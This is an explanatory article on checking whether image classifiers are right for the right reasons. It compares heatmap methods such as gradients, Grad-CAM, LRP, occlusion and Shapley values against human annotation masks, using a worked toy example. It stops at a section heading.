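# Using heatmaps to check whether an image classifier relies on the features a human would require

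## What does it mean for a classifier to be right for the right reason?

An image classifier is a program that sorts images into fixed categories, such as species of bird or types of tumour. It can give the right label for a reason no person would accept. It may label photographs of boats correctly because of the water under the boats, and then fail on a boat in a dry dock. Researchers look for such faults with heatmaps, which score each part of an image by how much it mattered to the classifier's output. People can then compare the high-scoring parts with the parts they would want a sound decision to rest on. The comparison is easy to misread, because a poor match can come from the classifier or from the heatmap.

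### From pixels to a label

An image classifier receives an image as a grid of numbers that record the colour and brightness of each pixel. It turns this grid into one score for each category, or class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. For a yes-or-no question, one score and a threshold are enough. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) write this computation as ŷ = g(f(x)) in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*. The image is x, the feature extractor f turns its pixels into numbers that describe its content, and the classifier head g turns those numbers into the prediction ŷ. In a neural network, the usual kind of classifier today, f consists of many layers of simple arithmetic with very many adjustable weights. A training procedure changes these weights little by little until the scores fit the labels on a large set of example images.

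Developers then run the classifier on test images that were not used in training and measure its test accuracy, which is how often it gives the right label. Test accuracy does not show which pixels the classifier used to choose a label. Two classifiers that follow quite different rules get the same accuracy if the rules give the same labels on the test images.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues describe a small experiment in which a classifier was right for the wrong reason. They trained a simple three-layer network to tell stars from moons, using images in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three features separated the classes in these images: shape, number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) and position. The network learned to use position. It did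 well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to that of random guessing when position no longer matched class.

Geirhos and colleagues call a decision rule a "shortcut" if it does well on standard tests but fails when conditions change. The feature that such a rule relies on is also called a shortcut. It predicts the label in the training data, but people would not accept it as a reason for the label. Grass is a shortcut for "cow" if most cows in the training photographs stand on grass, and a classifier that relies on grass may fail to recognize a cow on a beach.

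A test set with changed conditions can expose a shortcut. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, used a set of small clothing images with decoy pixels that indicated the class during training. Their network reached 97% accuracy on the training images but 48% on test images where the decoys were misleading. But testers have to know what to vary. If nobody had suspected the decoys, an ordinary test set containing the same decoys would have made the classifier look very good.

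The boat example comes from *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015), which compared a deep network with an older type of classifier that summarises local image statistics. Their average precision (a measure of how well a classifier ranks true examples above the rest) on the class "boat" was fairly close, at 77.2% for the network and 70.9% for the older classifier. Heatmaps placed most of the network's evidence on the boat and most of the older classifier's evidence on the water below it. On horses, where the gap was about one point, the older classifier relied on a copyright tag in the corner of the photographs. Both models are long obsolete, but the problem remains. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the limits of testing by behaviour, since one of two models with identical outputs may rely on robust features and the other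 on brittle shortcuts.

### Features, regions and mechanisms

A required feature is something in the image that people say a classifier must rely on to make a sound decision about a class. For a bird species, it might be the head. To compare a heatmap with a required feature, someone has to mark the feature in the image, and the marked pixels form the annotation mask. A radiologist's outline of a tumour, for example, defines an annotation mask.

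A heatmap is also called a "saliency map" or an "attribution map". In a photograph of a duck on a lake, a heatmap for the class "bird" might give the pixels of the head a score of 0.9 and the pixels of the sky 0.05. An attribution method computes such a map for a given classifier, image and class. Many such methods exist, and their heatmaps can differ even when the classifier, image and class are the same.

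A heatmap highlights parts of the input but doesn't show the computation between the input and the class score. Researchers describe that computation in terms of mechanisms. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) defines an internal mechanism as the causal relation between a model's components and its inputs for a given behaviour. In an image classifier, a mechanism is a part of the computation that carries evidence from some part of the image to the class score. For example, one mechanism could be a group of units that respond to the outline of a beak and raise the score for "bird". A second group might respond to the colour of the plumage around the beak, and a heatmap would show a single bright patch for both.

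Two more terms come from experiments that hide part of an image, for example by painting it black, and run the classifier again. Let N(x) be the label for the full image x. A region R is sufficient if the label stays the same when everything else is hidden, so N(only R visible) = N(x). It is necessary if hiding it changes the label, so N(everything but R visible) ≠ N(x). Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, add that the region must be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it meets the same condition. Without this requirement, the whole image would always be trivially sufficient.

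These regions can be odd. In one of their examples, a scatter of pixels from a photograph of a ladybird was sufficient for the label "ladybug". In a photograph of a colobus monkey, the muzzle was necessary, because masking it changed the network's answer to "guenon", another monkey. Across three networks and three image collections, the sufficient regions their own tool found covered about 4% of the image on average.

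Showing a classifier more of an image does not always help. When Kelly and Chockler added a handful of pixels from the same photograph to the sufficient region for "ladybug", the label changed to "adolescent newt". An image can also have more than one sufficient region. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) describes a search for minimal sets of regions that keep at least 90% of the original score when the rest of the image is blurred, and the search often finds several for a single image. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) similarly reports that, for a significant number of images, the classifier had several different paths to a confident prediction. This matters for heatmaps because they have to combine all the paths in one picture.

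### A toy classifier

An invented classifier with a rule short enough to work through by hand makes these definitions easier to check. An image has four parts that can be visible or hidden: a head (H), a wing (W), water (B) and a tag in the corner (T). Each letter stands for 1 when the part is visible and 0 when it is hidden. The score is

score = 3 × max(H, B) + 2 × W + 0 × T

The classifier adds 3 points to an image's score if it detects the head, the water or both, and 2 points if it detects the wing. The tag adds nothing. The classifier answers "bird" if the score is 4 or more. People require both the head and the wing to give that answer.

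| Visible parts | Points for H or B | Points for W | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H, W, B, T (full image) | 3 | 2 | 5 | bird |
| W, B, T (head hidden) | 3 | 2 | 5 | bird |
| H, W, T (water hidden) | 3 | 2 | 5 | bird |
| W, T (head and water hidden) | 0 | 2 | 2 | not bird |
| H, B, T (wing hidden) | 3 | 0 | 3 | not bird |
| H, W | 3 | 2 | 5 | bird |
| W, B | 3 | 2 | 5 | bird |

The full image scores 5. With the head hidden, it still scores 5 and the classifier still outputs "bird", because the water adds the three points that the head would have added. This classifier would label every bird correctly in a test set of whole birds photographed on lakes, but it would also label a loose wing floating on a pond as a bird.

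The image has two minimal sufficient regions, {H, W} and {W, B}. It also has two minimal necessary regions, the wing alone and the head together with the water. These facts depend on the image as well as the classifier. The head alone is not necessary here, but it would be if the same bird were on a lawn with no water in view, because hiding the head would then lower the score from 5 to 2.

Schramowski and colleagues sort predictions into three cases: right for the right reasons, wrong for the wrong reasons, and right for the wrong reasons. The toy classifier's answer on the lake photograph does not fit well into any of them. The head and wing together are enough for the answer, which suggests the right reason, but so are the water and wing, which suggests the wrong one. A lenient standard would ask only that the required features be sufficient, and the classifier meets it on every image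 that shows a head and a wing. A stricter standard would ask that each required feature also be necessary, and the classifier meets it on the lawn but not on the lake. The stricter standard seems closer to what people mean when they call a feature required, but a classifier with two good independent ways to recognise a bird would also fail it.

The rule also leaves open how the classifier computes "head or water". It might have separate detectors for heads and water and take the larger signal, or it might have a single detector that responds to either. Both versions give the same score for every combination of visible parts, so hiding parts and re-running the classifier cannot tell them apart. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) gives an exact example with two tiny networks, one with feedback loops and one without, whose outputs follow identical laws at a set delay. Trials that record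 only inputs and outputs at that delay can never distinguish the two networks, but recording from one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

The toy example is simpler than a real classifier. Each of its features is either present or absent, and showing more of the image never lowers the score. In a real network, showing more of the image can lower the score, as the example of the ladybird that was classified as a newt shows.

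### The classifier's reasons and the heatmap's accuracy

Laying a heatmap over an annotation mask compares the heatmap with the features people want the classifier to use. It does not directly show whether the classifier uses those features, or whether the heatmap reflects what the classifier uses, because the comparison leaves out the classifier's computation.

Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained a network to name the type of tumour in brain MRI slices, using a collection of 3,064 slices in which radiologists had outlined the tumours. For pituitary tumours, their standard network was right about 95% of the time, but the brightest point of the heatmap fell within the tumour's outline in only about 7% of cases. The network may have relied on something else, since earlier work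 had shown that the tumour type in this collection is predictable from information outside the tumour. Or the network may have used the tumour, and the heatmap may have marked the wrong place. Akter and colleagues say that their results do not settle whether features outside the tumour contributed.

It is possible to measure the two things separately, as Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, did for mammograms. To test the heatmaps, Jaheen replaced the highest-scoring pixels with values blended from their neighbours, did the same with the lowest-scoring pixels, and compared how far the classifier's score fell. The highest-scoring pixels mattered more in 94% to 99% of the images. To test the classifiers, Jaheen filled in the tumour and a narrow zone around it from the surrounding tissue, and compared the fall in score with the average fall for regions of the same shape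 elsewhere in the breast. No heatmap enters into this second test. It showed that the classifiers relied less on the tumour in dense breasts, where white tissue can hide it. The heatmaps thus did better than chance almost everywhere while the classifiers' reliance on the right evidence varied from one group of patients to another. (Better than chance is a low bar, of course.)

### Faithful and plausible heatmaps

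The usual terms for this distinction come from research on language-processing systems. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning behind the model's prediction. A heatmap can therefore be plausible without showing what the classifier used, and a faithful heatmap may look absurd.

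Suppose an attribution method gives the toy classifier's lake photograph a heatmap that highlights only the head and wing. The heatmap matches the annotation mask perfectly and would convince most people, but it omits the water, which can replace the head entirely in the classifier's rule. A heatmap that also highlighted the water would look worse but describe the rule better. Conversely, a heatmap that highlighted a corner tag would lead people to suspect a shortcut that this classifier does not have.

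The definition of faithfulness does not make fully clear how much a heatmap must include. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) sets a strict standard, requiring an explanation to identify every region that substantially influences the output and no others. Anyone applying this standard to the lake photograph must first decide which experiments count as evidence of influence. Hiding either the water or the head alone changes nothing, so a person who hides one part at a time would conclude that only the wing has any influence. But hiding the head and water together lowers the output by three points.

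Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from their distinction that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of the explanation or labels that people supply. If people already knew how the model reasoned, they would not need the explanation. They can judge whether the explanation agrees with their own idea of a good reason, but that is a test of plausibility. An annotation mask is a label that people supply, so a close match between heatmap and mask shows that the heatmap is plausible. The match is evidence about the classifier only if there is separate evidence that the heatmap is faithful.

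That separate evidence of faithfulness comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation method to fail on some inputs, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They ask for measures of how faithful a method is on particular tasks or kinds of input, but the field still has no agreed measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem because researchers can only assess it through indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and whose conclusions can change with the task and the model.

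## How is a heatmap computed, and what does it measure?

*Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) writes the number that an attribution method gives to a pixel p as h_p = H(x, f, p), where x is the image and f is the function that gives the class score. What this number measures depends on the method. Some methods measure how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly. Others measure how much the score falls when a region is removed, and others divide the whole score among the pixels. Judging whether a heatmap is faithful requires knowing which of these quantities it shows.

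### Gradients

The gradient of the class score with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the score changes as the pixel's value changes. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, arrive at gradients by way of a linear classifier, S(I) = w·I + b. There each pixel of the image I has a fixed weight in w, and the size of the weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network has no such fixed weights, but close to any given image I₀ a linear function approximates its score, with the weights

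w = ∂S/∂I at I = I₀

The absolute values of these weights form the heatmap. A colour pixel has three weights, and Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest absolute value. One backward pass through the network, from the score to the pixels, computes all the weights, so the method is very fast.

A high value marks a pixel where a small change would alter the score a lot, which is different from a pixel that contributed a lot to the score. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with two investments. Suppose the capital after ten years is C = 1.05 × x₁ + 10 × x₂, and someone puts $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But the first supplied $105,000 of the final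 $115,000. Multiplying each gradient by its input, a method known as gradient × input, gives these contributions. Samek and colleagues argue that gradients in images indicate what change would make a picture more or less like a car, not which parts of the picture are evidence for a car.

Gradients also vanish where the score has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the output is 1 rather than 0 only because of x. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a small network with two inputs whose output stops rising once the inputs add up to 1. With both inputs at 1, both gradients are zero, and setting either input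 alone to zero doesn't change the output. The head and the water in the toy classifier are related in much the same way. A blank patch in a gradient heatmap is therefore weak evidence that the classifier ignored the patch.

Sundararajan and colleagues deal with flat stretches by computing gradients at many points instead of one. Their method, integrated gradients, needs a baseline image x′ that stands for the absence of evidence, usually a black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the photograph x, averages each pixel's gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the change in the pixel:

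IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the class score, i is the pixel, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the photograph. For the function f above, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the difference between the input and the baseline, 2, gives 1, which is the change in the output. In general, the scores of all pixels add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. If the photograph scores 0.90 and the black image scores 0.05, the pixel scores add up to 0.85. In practice, computing the integral takes between 20 and 300 gradient computations.

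An integrated-gradients score is a pixel's share of the difference in the classifier's output between the photograph and the baseline, so it depends on the choice of baseline. A pixel with the same value in both images always scores zero, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. Against a black baseline, a crow's black feathers would score close to zero, however much the classifier relied on them. The scores also depend on the path from the baseline to the photograph. Sundararajan and colleagues note that completeness holds for any path on which no pixel's value reverses direction, though different paths can divide the same total differently. They prefer the straight line partly because it treats interchangeable inputs alike.

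### Passing the score back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also divides the score among the pixels, but needs no gradients. It starts with the class score and hands it down from layer to layer until it reaches the image. Suppose unit j in one layer holds a relevance Rⱼ, and let zᵢⱼ be what unit i in the layer below contributed to unit j, which is its activation times the connecting weight. The basic rule is

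Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

where k runs over all the units that feed unit j. If a unit with relevance 6 received contributions of 2 and 1 from two units below, they get 4 and 2. Each unit then adds up what it gets from all the units above it. Since every layer passes on what it received, the pixel scores add up to the class score, apart from what constant terms in the network absorb. Negative scores mark evidence against the class, which the absolute values in a plain gradient map can't do.

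The rule works poorly when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because the denominator approaches zero. Samek and colleagues describe two fixes. One adds a small number to the denominator, and the other treats positive and negative contributions separately. These versions give different heatmaps for the same classifier, so an LRP score is a pixel's share of the class score under the particular rule used.

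Ancona and colleagues prove that the version with the small added number equals gradient × input in networks whose only nonlinear step is replacing negative values with zero, a very common design. In those networks, it therefore also gives an input no credit where small changes to that input leave the output unchanged. Shrikumar and colleagues avoid this with a related method, DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference image and passes back the difference. In their two-input example, both inputs then get credit.

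Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP and DeepLIFT can give different heatmaps for two networks whose outputs agree on every input. They consider this a defect because they think an attribution should explain the output, not the implementation. The objection is less clear-cut for someone who wants to know about mechanisms, because two versions of the toy classifier, one with separate detectors for head and water and one with a shared detector, do work differently. However, a difference between their heatmaps would not show which network has which design.

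### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, stops partway back to the pixels. It was designed for convolutional networks, which slide many small pattern detectors across the image. Each detector produces a feature map, a grid that records how strongly it responded at each position. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, use the last convolutional layer, on the reasoning that its detectors respond to things like object parts while its maps still preserve position. Write Aᵏ for the k-th feature map and y for the score of the chosen class. The steps are:

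1. Compute the gradient of y with respect to every cell of every feature map.
2. Average the gradients within each map to get one weight per map: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ, where Z is the number of cells.
3. Multiply each map by its weight, add the maps together and replace negative values with zero: L = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ).
4. Enlarge L to the size of the image.

For the class "bird", a beak detector might have a weight of 2 and a whisker detector a weight of −1. A cell where the beak detector responds with 3 and the whisker detector with 1 gets 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. A cell where only the whisker detector responds gets a negative number, which step 3 turns into zero.

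A Grad-CAM heatmap shows where the detectors that raise the class score were active, and it is specific to that class. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, the Grad-CAM map for "cat" covers only the cat, whereas the finer pixel-level methods Selvaraju and colleagues compared gave nearly identical maps for both animals.

The drawback is that the map is coarse. In the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, it has 14 × 14 cells, so in an image 224 pixels wide, each cell stands for a block of 16 × 16 pixels. Enlarging the map makes it smoother but adds no information. Each cell also draws on an area of the image wider than its own block. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge that their map locates the cat but leaves unclear why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular. The stripes appear only when they multiply the map by a finer one. Grad-CAM also cannot show evidence against the class, because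 step 3 discards it. It cannot show that a detector helps in one part of the image and hurts in another, because step 2 gives each detector a single weight for the whole image.

### Attention rollout, and what people call attention heatmaps

A vision transformer instead cuts the image into square patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, each token takes in information from the others, and attention weights determine how much comes from each. An extra token, the class token, collects information from the patches, and the classifier computes the label from this token.

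It is tempting to read the attention weights of the last layer as a heatmap. But by then each token already contains a mixture of information from many patches. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced attention rollout to trace the mixture back to the input. If Wₗ holds the attention weights of layer l, averaged over the several sets of weights that each layer has, then

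Aₗ = 0.5 × Wₗ + 0.5 × I

R = A_L × … × A₂ × A₁

The identity matrix I accounts for the residual connection, which carries each token's own content forward, and L is the number of layers. The multiplication adds up the contributions of every route from a patch to the class token. If the class token takes 0.4 of its content from one token, which took 0.5 of its own content from patch 7, that route adds 0.2 to patch 7's score. *GMAR* (2025) multiplies W + I without the factor of 0.5. When each token's attention weights add up to 1, this changes the scale of the map but not its pattern.

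Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on language models. On a small model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural, the final-layer rollout scores had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the effect of blanking out each word, compared with 0.29 for the raw attention weights. On a sentiment model, the correlations with input gradients were only 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention. Abnar and Zuidema urge caution because rollout makes many simplifying assumptions. *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) notes that researchers later extended the method to vision.

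Rollout estimates how much of each patch reaches the class token, assuming that attention weights are the right measure of mixing. The formula uses only those weights, not what the tokens contain. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses words such as "influence" to describe the rollout calculation, not how the network's internal states actually change. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) argues that rollout is still closer to a transformer's own routing of information than gradient-based methods are, but points out that it isn't specific to a class. For the photograph of the dog and the cat, rollout would give the same map for both labels.

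The phrase "attention heatmap" often causes confusion because it doesn't identify the method used to compute the map. In their survey, Wan and colleagues place the heatmaps of Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and LRP under the heading "attention" because these maps show which regions matter. In many papers, an "attention heatmap" is a Grad-CAM map of a convolutional network, which may have no attention weights.

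### Hiding parts of the image

All the methods so far need access to the inside of the network. Methods that hide parts of the image, like the tests for sufficient and necessary regions, need only its output. For occlusion, the simplest of them, let D be the set of all parts of the image and u(S) the score when only the parts in S are visible. The score of part i is

aᵢ = u(D) − u(D without i)

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes an early use of the idea to test whether a classifier relies on the object or on its surroundings. The experimenter moves a grey square across the image and records the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made the probability of "pomeranian" drop sharply, and "tennis ball" became the most probable label. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature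 map in a late layer responded to text on the car, but the classifier was most sensitive to a wheel.

The paper concludes from such examples that the model locates objects and isn't just using the scene around them. The examples do show that the objects mattered, but they are weaker evidence that the surroundings didn't, because occlusion gives a low score to anything that has a substitute elsewhere in the image. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) warns that removing features one at a time can give every feature in a correlated group a score near zero, even if the group matters a great deal.

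The result also depends on how one hides parts of the image. Ancona and colleagues covered the same image with grey squares of different sizes, and only the larger squares produced a map focused on the main subject. Covert and colleagues argue that blurring a region doesn't fully remove it, since the output still depends on the blurred pixels. A grey or black square removes more, but it creates an image unlike those in the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone.

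Random masking hides many regions at once. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, define the importance of a pixel p as the average score over random masks that leave the pixel visible:

s(p) = E[f(x ⊙ M) | M(p) = 1]

M is a random mask in which 1 marks a visible pixel and 0 a hidden one, and x ⊙ M is the image with the mask applied. Hiding pixels independently would give an enormous number of possible masks, and slight changes to scattered pixels can distort the classifier's score. Petsiuk and colleagues instead draw small random grids, enlarge them into soft-edged masks and shift them by a random amount. For a photograph of several sheep that a network had partly labelled "cow", the map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep.

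If each part of the toy classifier's lake photograph is visible half the time, the average is 4.25 for the wing, 4 each for the head and the water, and 3.25 for the tag. The tag has no influence on the score, and its 3.25 is just the average over all masks, so only the differences between parts are informative. The method also can't show which parts depend on each other to affect the score, because it averages over all the combinations.

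### Shapley values and two heatmaps of one photograph

Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Imagine uncovering the parts of an image one by one in a random order and crediting each part with the rise in score when it appears. The Shapley value of a part is its average credit over all possible orders. With d parts and u as before,

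φᵢ = (1/d) Σ_S [u(S with i) − u(S)] / C(d − 1, |S|)

The sum runs over every set S of parts that does not include i, and C(d − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets of the same size as S. The values add up to the difference between the score of the full image and the score with everything hidden. Two parts that always add the same amount get equal values, and a part that never adds anything gets zero. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) based the widely used SHAP method on a proof that only one set of additive scores has certain desirable properties.

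An exact calculation requires evaluating all 2ᵈ sets of an image's d parts, which is infeasible when each of the 10,000 pixels in a 100 × 100 image is a part. Researchers therefore treat groups of pixels as single parts or estimate the average from a sample of orders. Many of the partly uncovered images are unlike anything in the training data, and Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that this distorts the scores.

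The toy classifier has only four parts, so both methods are easy to work out by hand. Its score is 3 × max(H, B) + 2 × W + 0 × T, which is 5 for the full lake photograph. Hiding only the wing lowers the score to 3, while hiding any other single part leaves it at 5, so the occlusion map gives 2 to the wing and 0 to the rest.

The Shapley map gives each part the average number of points it adds when the parts are uncovered one at a time, taken over every possible order. Whichever of the head and the water appears first adds 3 points, and the other then adds nothing. Each comes first in half the orders, so each averages 1.5. The wing always adds 2 points, and the tag never adds any.

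| Part | Loss when only this part is hidden | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Head (H) | 0 | 1.5 |
| Water (B) | 0 | 1.5 |
| Wing (W) | 2 | 2 |
| Tag (T) | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 2 | 5 |

The two maps give different values for the head and the water, and both are correct. The middle column shows how much the score would drop if one part were removed from this photograph and the rest stayed. Removing the head would not lower the score, because the water makes up for it. The right-hand column divides all 5 points among the parts. The head and the water play the same role, so each gets half of the 3 points they contribute.

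Neither column shows that the head and the water can replace each other. A classifier with the rule 3 + 2 × W ignores both of them, yet it has the same occlusion map as the toy classifier. A classifier with the rule 1.5 × H + 1.5 × B + 2 × W has the same Shapley map as the toy classifier. If the head were hidden, its score would drop to 3.5 and it would stop answering "bird", while the toy classifier would still answer "bird".

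Ancona and colleagues test for this kind of failure by adding up the scores of any n features and comparing the sum with the actual loss when all n are removed together. Removing both the head and the water causes a loss of 3, which matches the sum of their Shapley values, but their occlusion scores add up to 0. Removing the head alone causes no loss, which matches its occlusion score of 0 but not its Shapley value of 1.5. Ancona and colleagues prove that none of the methods they compared, including occlusion, integrated gradients and LRP, can pass this test for every n unless the classifier behaves linearly, because a single score per feature can't also represent the interactions between features.

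Methods that divide the whole score can also disagree. Suppose the water were slightly faint, with B = 0.9 instead of 1. Against a baseline of zero, integrated gradients would give the head all 3 points and the water none, because the head is larger all along the path. The Shapley values would be 1.65 for the head and 1.35 for the water. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which the output is the smaller of two inputs, and say it seems "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

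### From scores to a region

Researchers often need to turn a heatmap into a region with a boundary before they can compare it with an annotation mask or say that something lies inside it. They usually do this by choosing a threshold and keeping the pixels that score above it. To test how well Grad-CAM locates objects, Selvaraju and colleagues kept the pixels above 15% of the map's highest value and drew a box around the largest connected piece. Simonyan and colleagues instead ranked the pixels, took the top 5% as examples of the object and the bottom 30% as examples of the background, and used a colour-based segmentation program to assign the rest.

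These choices have different side effects. A cut at a percentage of the maximum depends on the single highest pixel, so one extreme value can shrink the region to almost nothing. A cut by rank always keeps the same area. The top 5% of a 224 × 224 image is about 2,500 pixels, whether the classifier relied on a beak or on the whole scene. The colour-based step helps outline an object, since a heatmap may cover only its most distinctive part, but it adds pixels that the classifier may not have used. If the method gives negative scores, the analyst also has to decide whether the region should include pixels that count strongly against the class.

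The highest value in both toy heatmaps is 2, so a threshold of 15% of the maximum is 0.3. At that threshold, the Shapley map highlights the head, the water and the wing, while the occlusion map highlights only the wing. Raising the threshold to 80%, or 1.6, leaves only the wing in the Shapley map too. The occlusion map doesn't highlight the water at any threshold above zero. Whether a heatmap includes the mechanism that carries evidence from the water to the score therefore depends on the heatmap method and the threshold, even when the classifier and the photograph are the same.

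## Who decides which features are required, and how are they marked?

Like a heatmap, an annotation mask depends on choices. Someone has to decide which features a sound decision about a class must rest on, and someone, often a different person, has to mark them in the images. In *Less is More*, Kondapaneni, Marks and colleagues (2024) took two to four distinguishing features for each of five bird species from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology's identification guide and outlined them by hand in 300 photographs. Larger collections such as RIVAL10 and ClickMe use crowds of non-experts, which is cheaper, but *AutoSIGHT* (2025) warns that annotators of mixed skill can mark features an expert would disregard. A classifier that ignored such a feature would then score badly, even though an expert would ignore it too.

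### Boxes, outlines and parts

A bounding box, the smallest upright rectangle that contains the object, is the quickest mark to make. An outline takes longer but leaves out the background. For a round object, about a fifth of the box is background. For a heron with its neck stretched out diagonally, background could fill most of the box, and a heatmap that highlighted reeds inside the box would still count as highlighting the bird. An annotator can also mark just a band along the object's edge or a single point near its middle.

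An outline of the whole bird is a lenient standard, because it includes feathers that look the same in many other species. Annotators can instead mark named parts, such as the head or the wing, or only the area an expert would use to identify the species. Kondapaneni and colleagues started from a collection of bird photographs that already had labels for parts and their attributes, but found that these labels alone could not distinguish very similar species.

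### Where the object is and what sets it apart

In *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Tjoa and Guan built a set of artificial images with separate labels for an object's location and its distinguishing features. The images fall into ten classes, and each shows a simple cell or no cell. Some classes differ by a bar or a plus sign across a round cell, some by the colour of a rectangular cell's border, and some by whether the cell has one, three or eight tails. The program that draws each cell also draws its mask, in which pixels that distinguish the class have the value 0.9, the rest of the cell 0.4 and the background 0.

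Tjoa and Guan score a heatmap by sorting its values into matching bands. A marked pixel counts as a hit only if its value falls in the right band, so a very high value on the body of the cell is an error, even though it is on the object. The networks labelled 95% to 99% of the images correctly, but most attribution methods recovered few of the marked pixels, partly because they left the body of the cell blank. If only a bar separates two classes, though, a classifier has little reason to use the body, so a heatmap that leaves it blank may be accurate.

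Tjoa and Guan admit that the marking takes judgement even in images as simple as these. The plain round cell differs from the barred one in having no bar, which leaves nothing to outline, so their program assigns the 0.9 to the plain cell's border.

The features that distinguish a class also depend on which classes it is compared with. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, separate the questions "why husky?", "why husky and not shih-tzu?" and "why dog?". Fur texture may help to tell a husky from a shih-tzu but not a dog from a cat. An annotator who marks the required features of a husky therefore needs to know which other classes the classifier has to rule out.

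Many heatmaps cannot reflect such a distinction, because many widely used attribution methods produce nearly the same map regardless of the class label, as Williamson, Ji and Dwyer found in *CASE* (2025).

### All of these parts, or any of them

A list of required parts leaves open whether a classifier must use all of them or whether some will do. Ghobrial, Hond and colleagues (2023), in *A Trustworthiness Score to Evaluate DNN Predictions*, write their requirements as engineers write specifications. The detection of a person "shall include" facial landmarks, a palm and legs. Separate detectors look for these features in the image, and the score of a detection is

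TS = Σ_z β_z × a_z × R_z

R_z is the overlap between feature z and the region that explains the detection. The switch a_z is 1 if this overlap reaches a set minimum (70% in the experiments) and 0 otherwise. The weight β_z sets how much the feature counts. A detection passes if TS exceeds a threshold.

Read literally, "shall include" requires all the features, but the weighted sum also allows other rules. If every weight is 1, a threshold of 2.5 requires the face, the palm and the legs, a threshold of 1.5 requires at least two of them, and a threshold of 0.5 requires at least one. If the face has a weight of 2 and the others each have a weight of 1, a threshold of 2.5 requires the face and at least one other feature. The sum can't express every rule, however. No weights can accept "face and palm" and "legs and feet" while rejecting "face and legs" and "palm and feet", because the combined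 score of the two accepted pairs equals that of the two rejected pairs.

The threshold also determines whether a detection is accepted when a part is hidden. A person sitting behind a desk has no visible legs, so a rule that required every part would reject a correct detection. A lower threshold could accept it based on the face and palm. In the experiments, a score based on the face alone was worse than the detector's own confidence at separating correct from incorrect detections, probably because many people in photographs have their backs to the camera. Adding the palm helped slightly, and adding the legs made the score better than the detector's confidence. Ghobrial and colleagues conclude that the list of required parts has to represent the object well enough.

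The method shows less about the detector's reasons than its name suggests. Ghobrial and colleagues set the threshold for how many parts were enough by finding the best balance between false alarms and misses in the data. They also used the detector's whole bounding box as the explanation, although the detector may not have used everything inside it, such as the person's face. They note that a heatmap could replace the box for an image classifier, which would make the score a closer test of what the classifier relied on.

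Kondapaneni and colleagues handle hidden parts more simply, by marking a feature only in photographs where it is visible. The classifier is then required to use the red feathers under a waxwing's tail only if they are in view. This seems fairer, but a photograph that shows none of the required features gets an empty mask, which no heatmap can match. It makes more sense to set such a photograph aside and ask whether the classifier should have labeled it confidently at all.

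### When the requirement is a property

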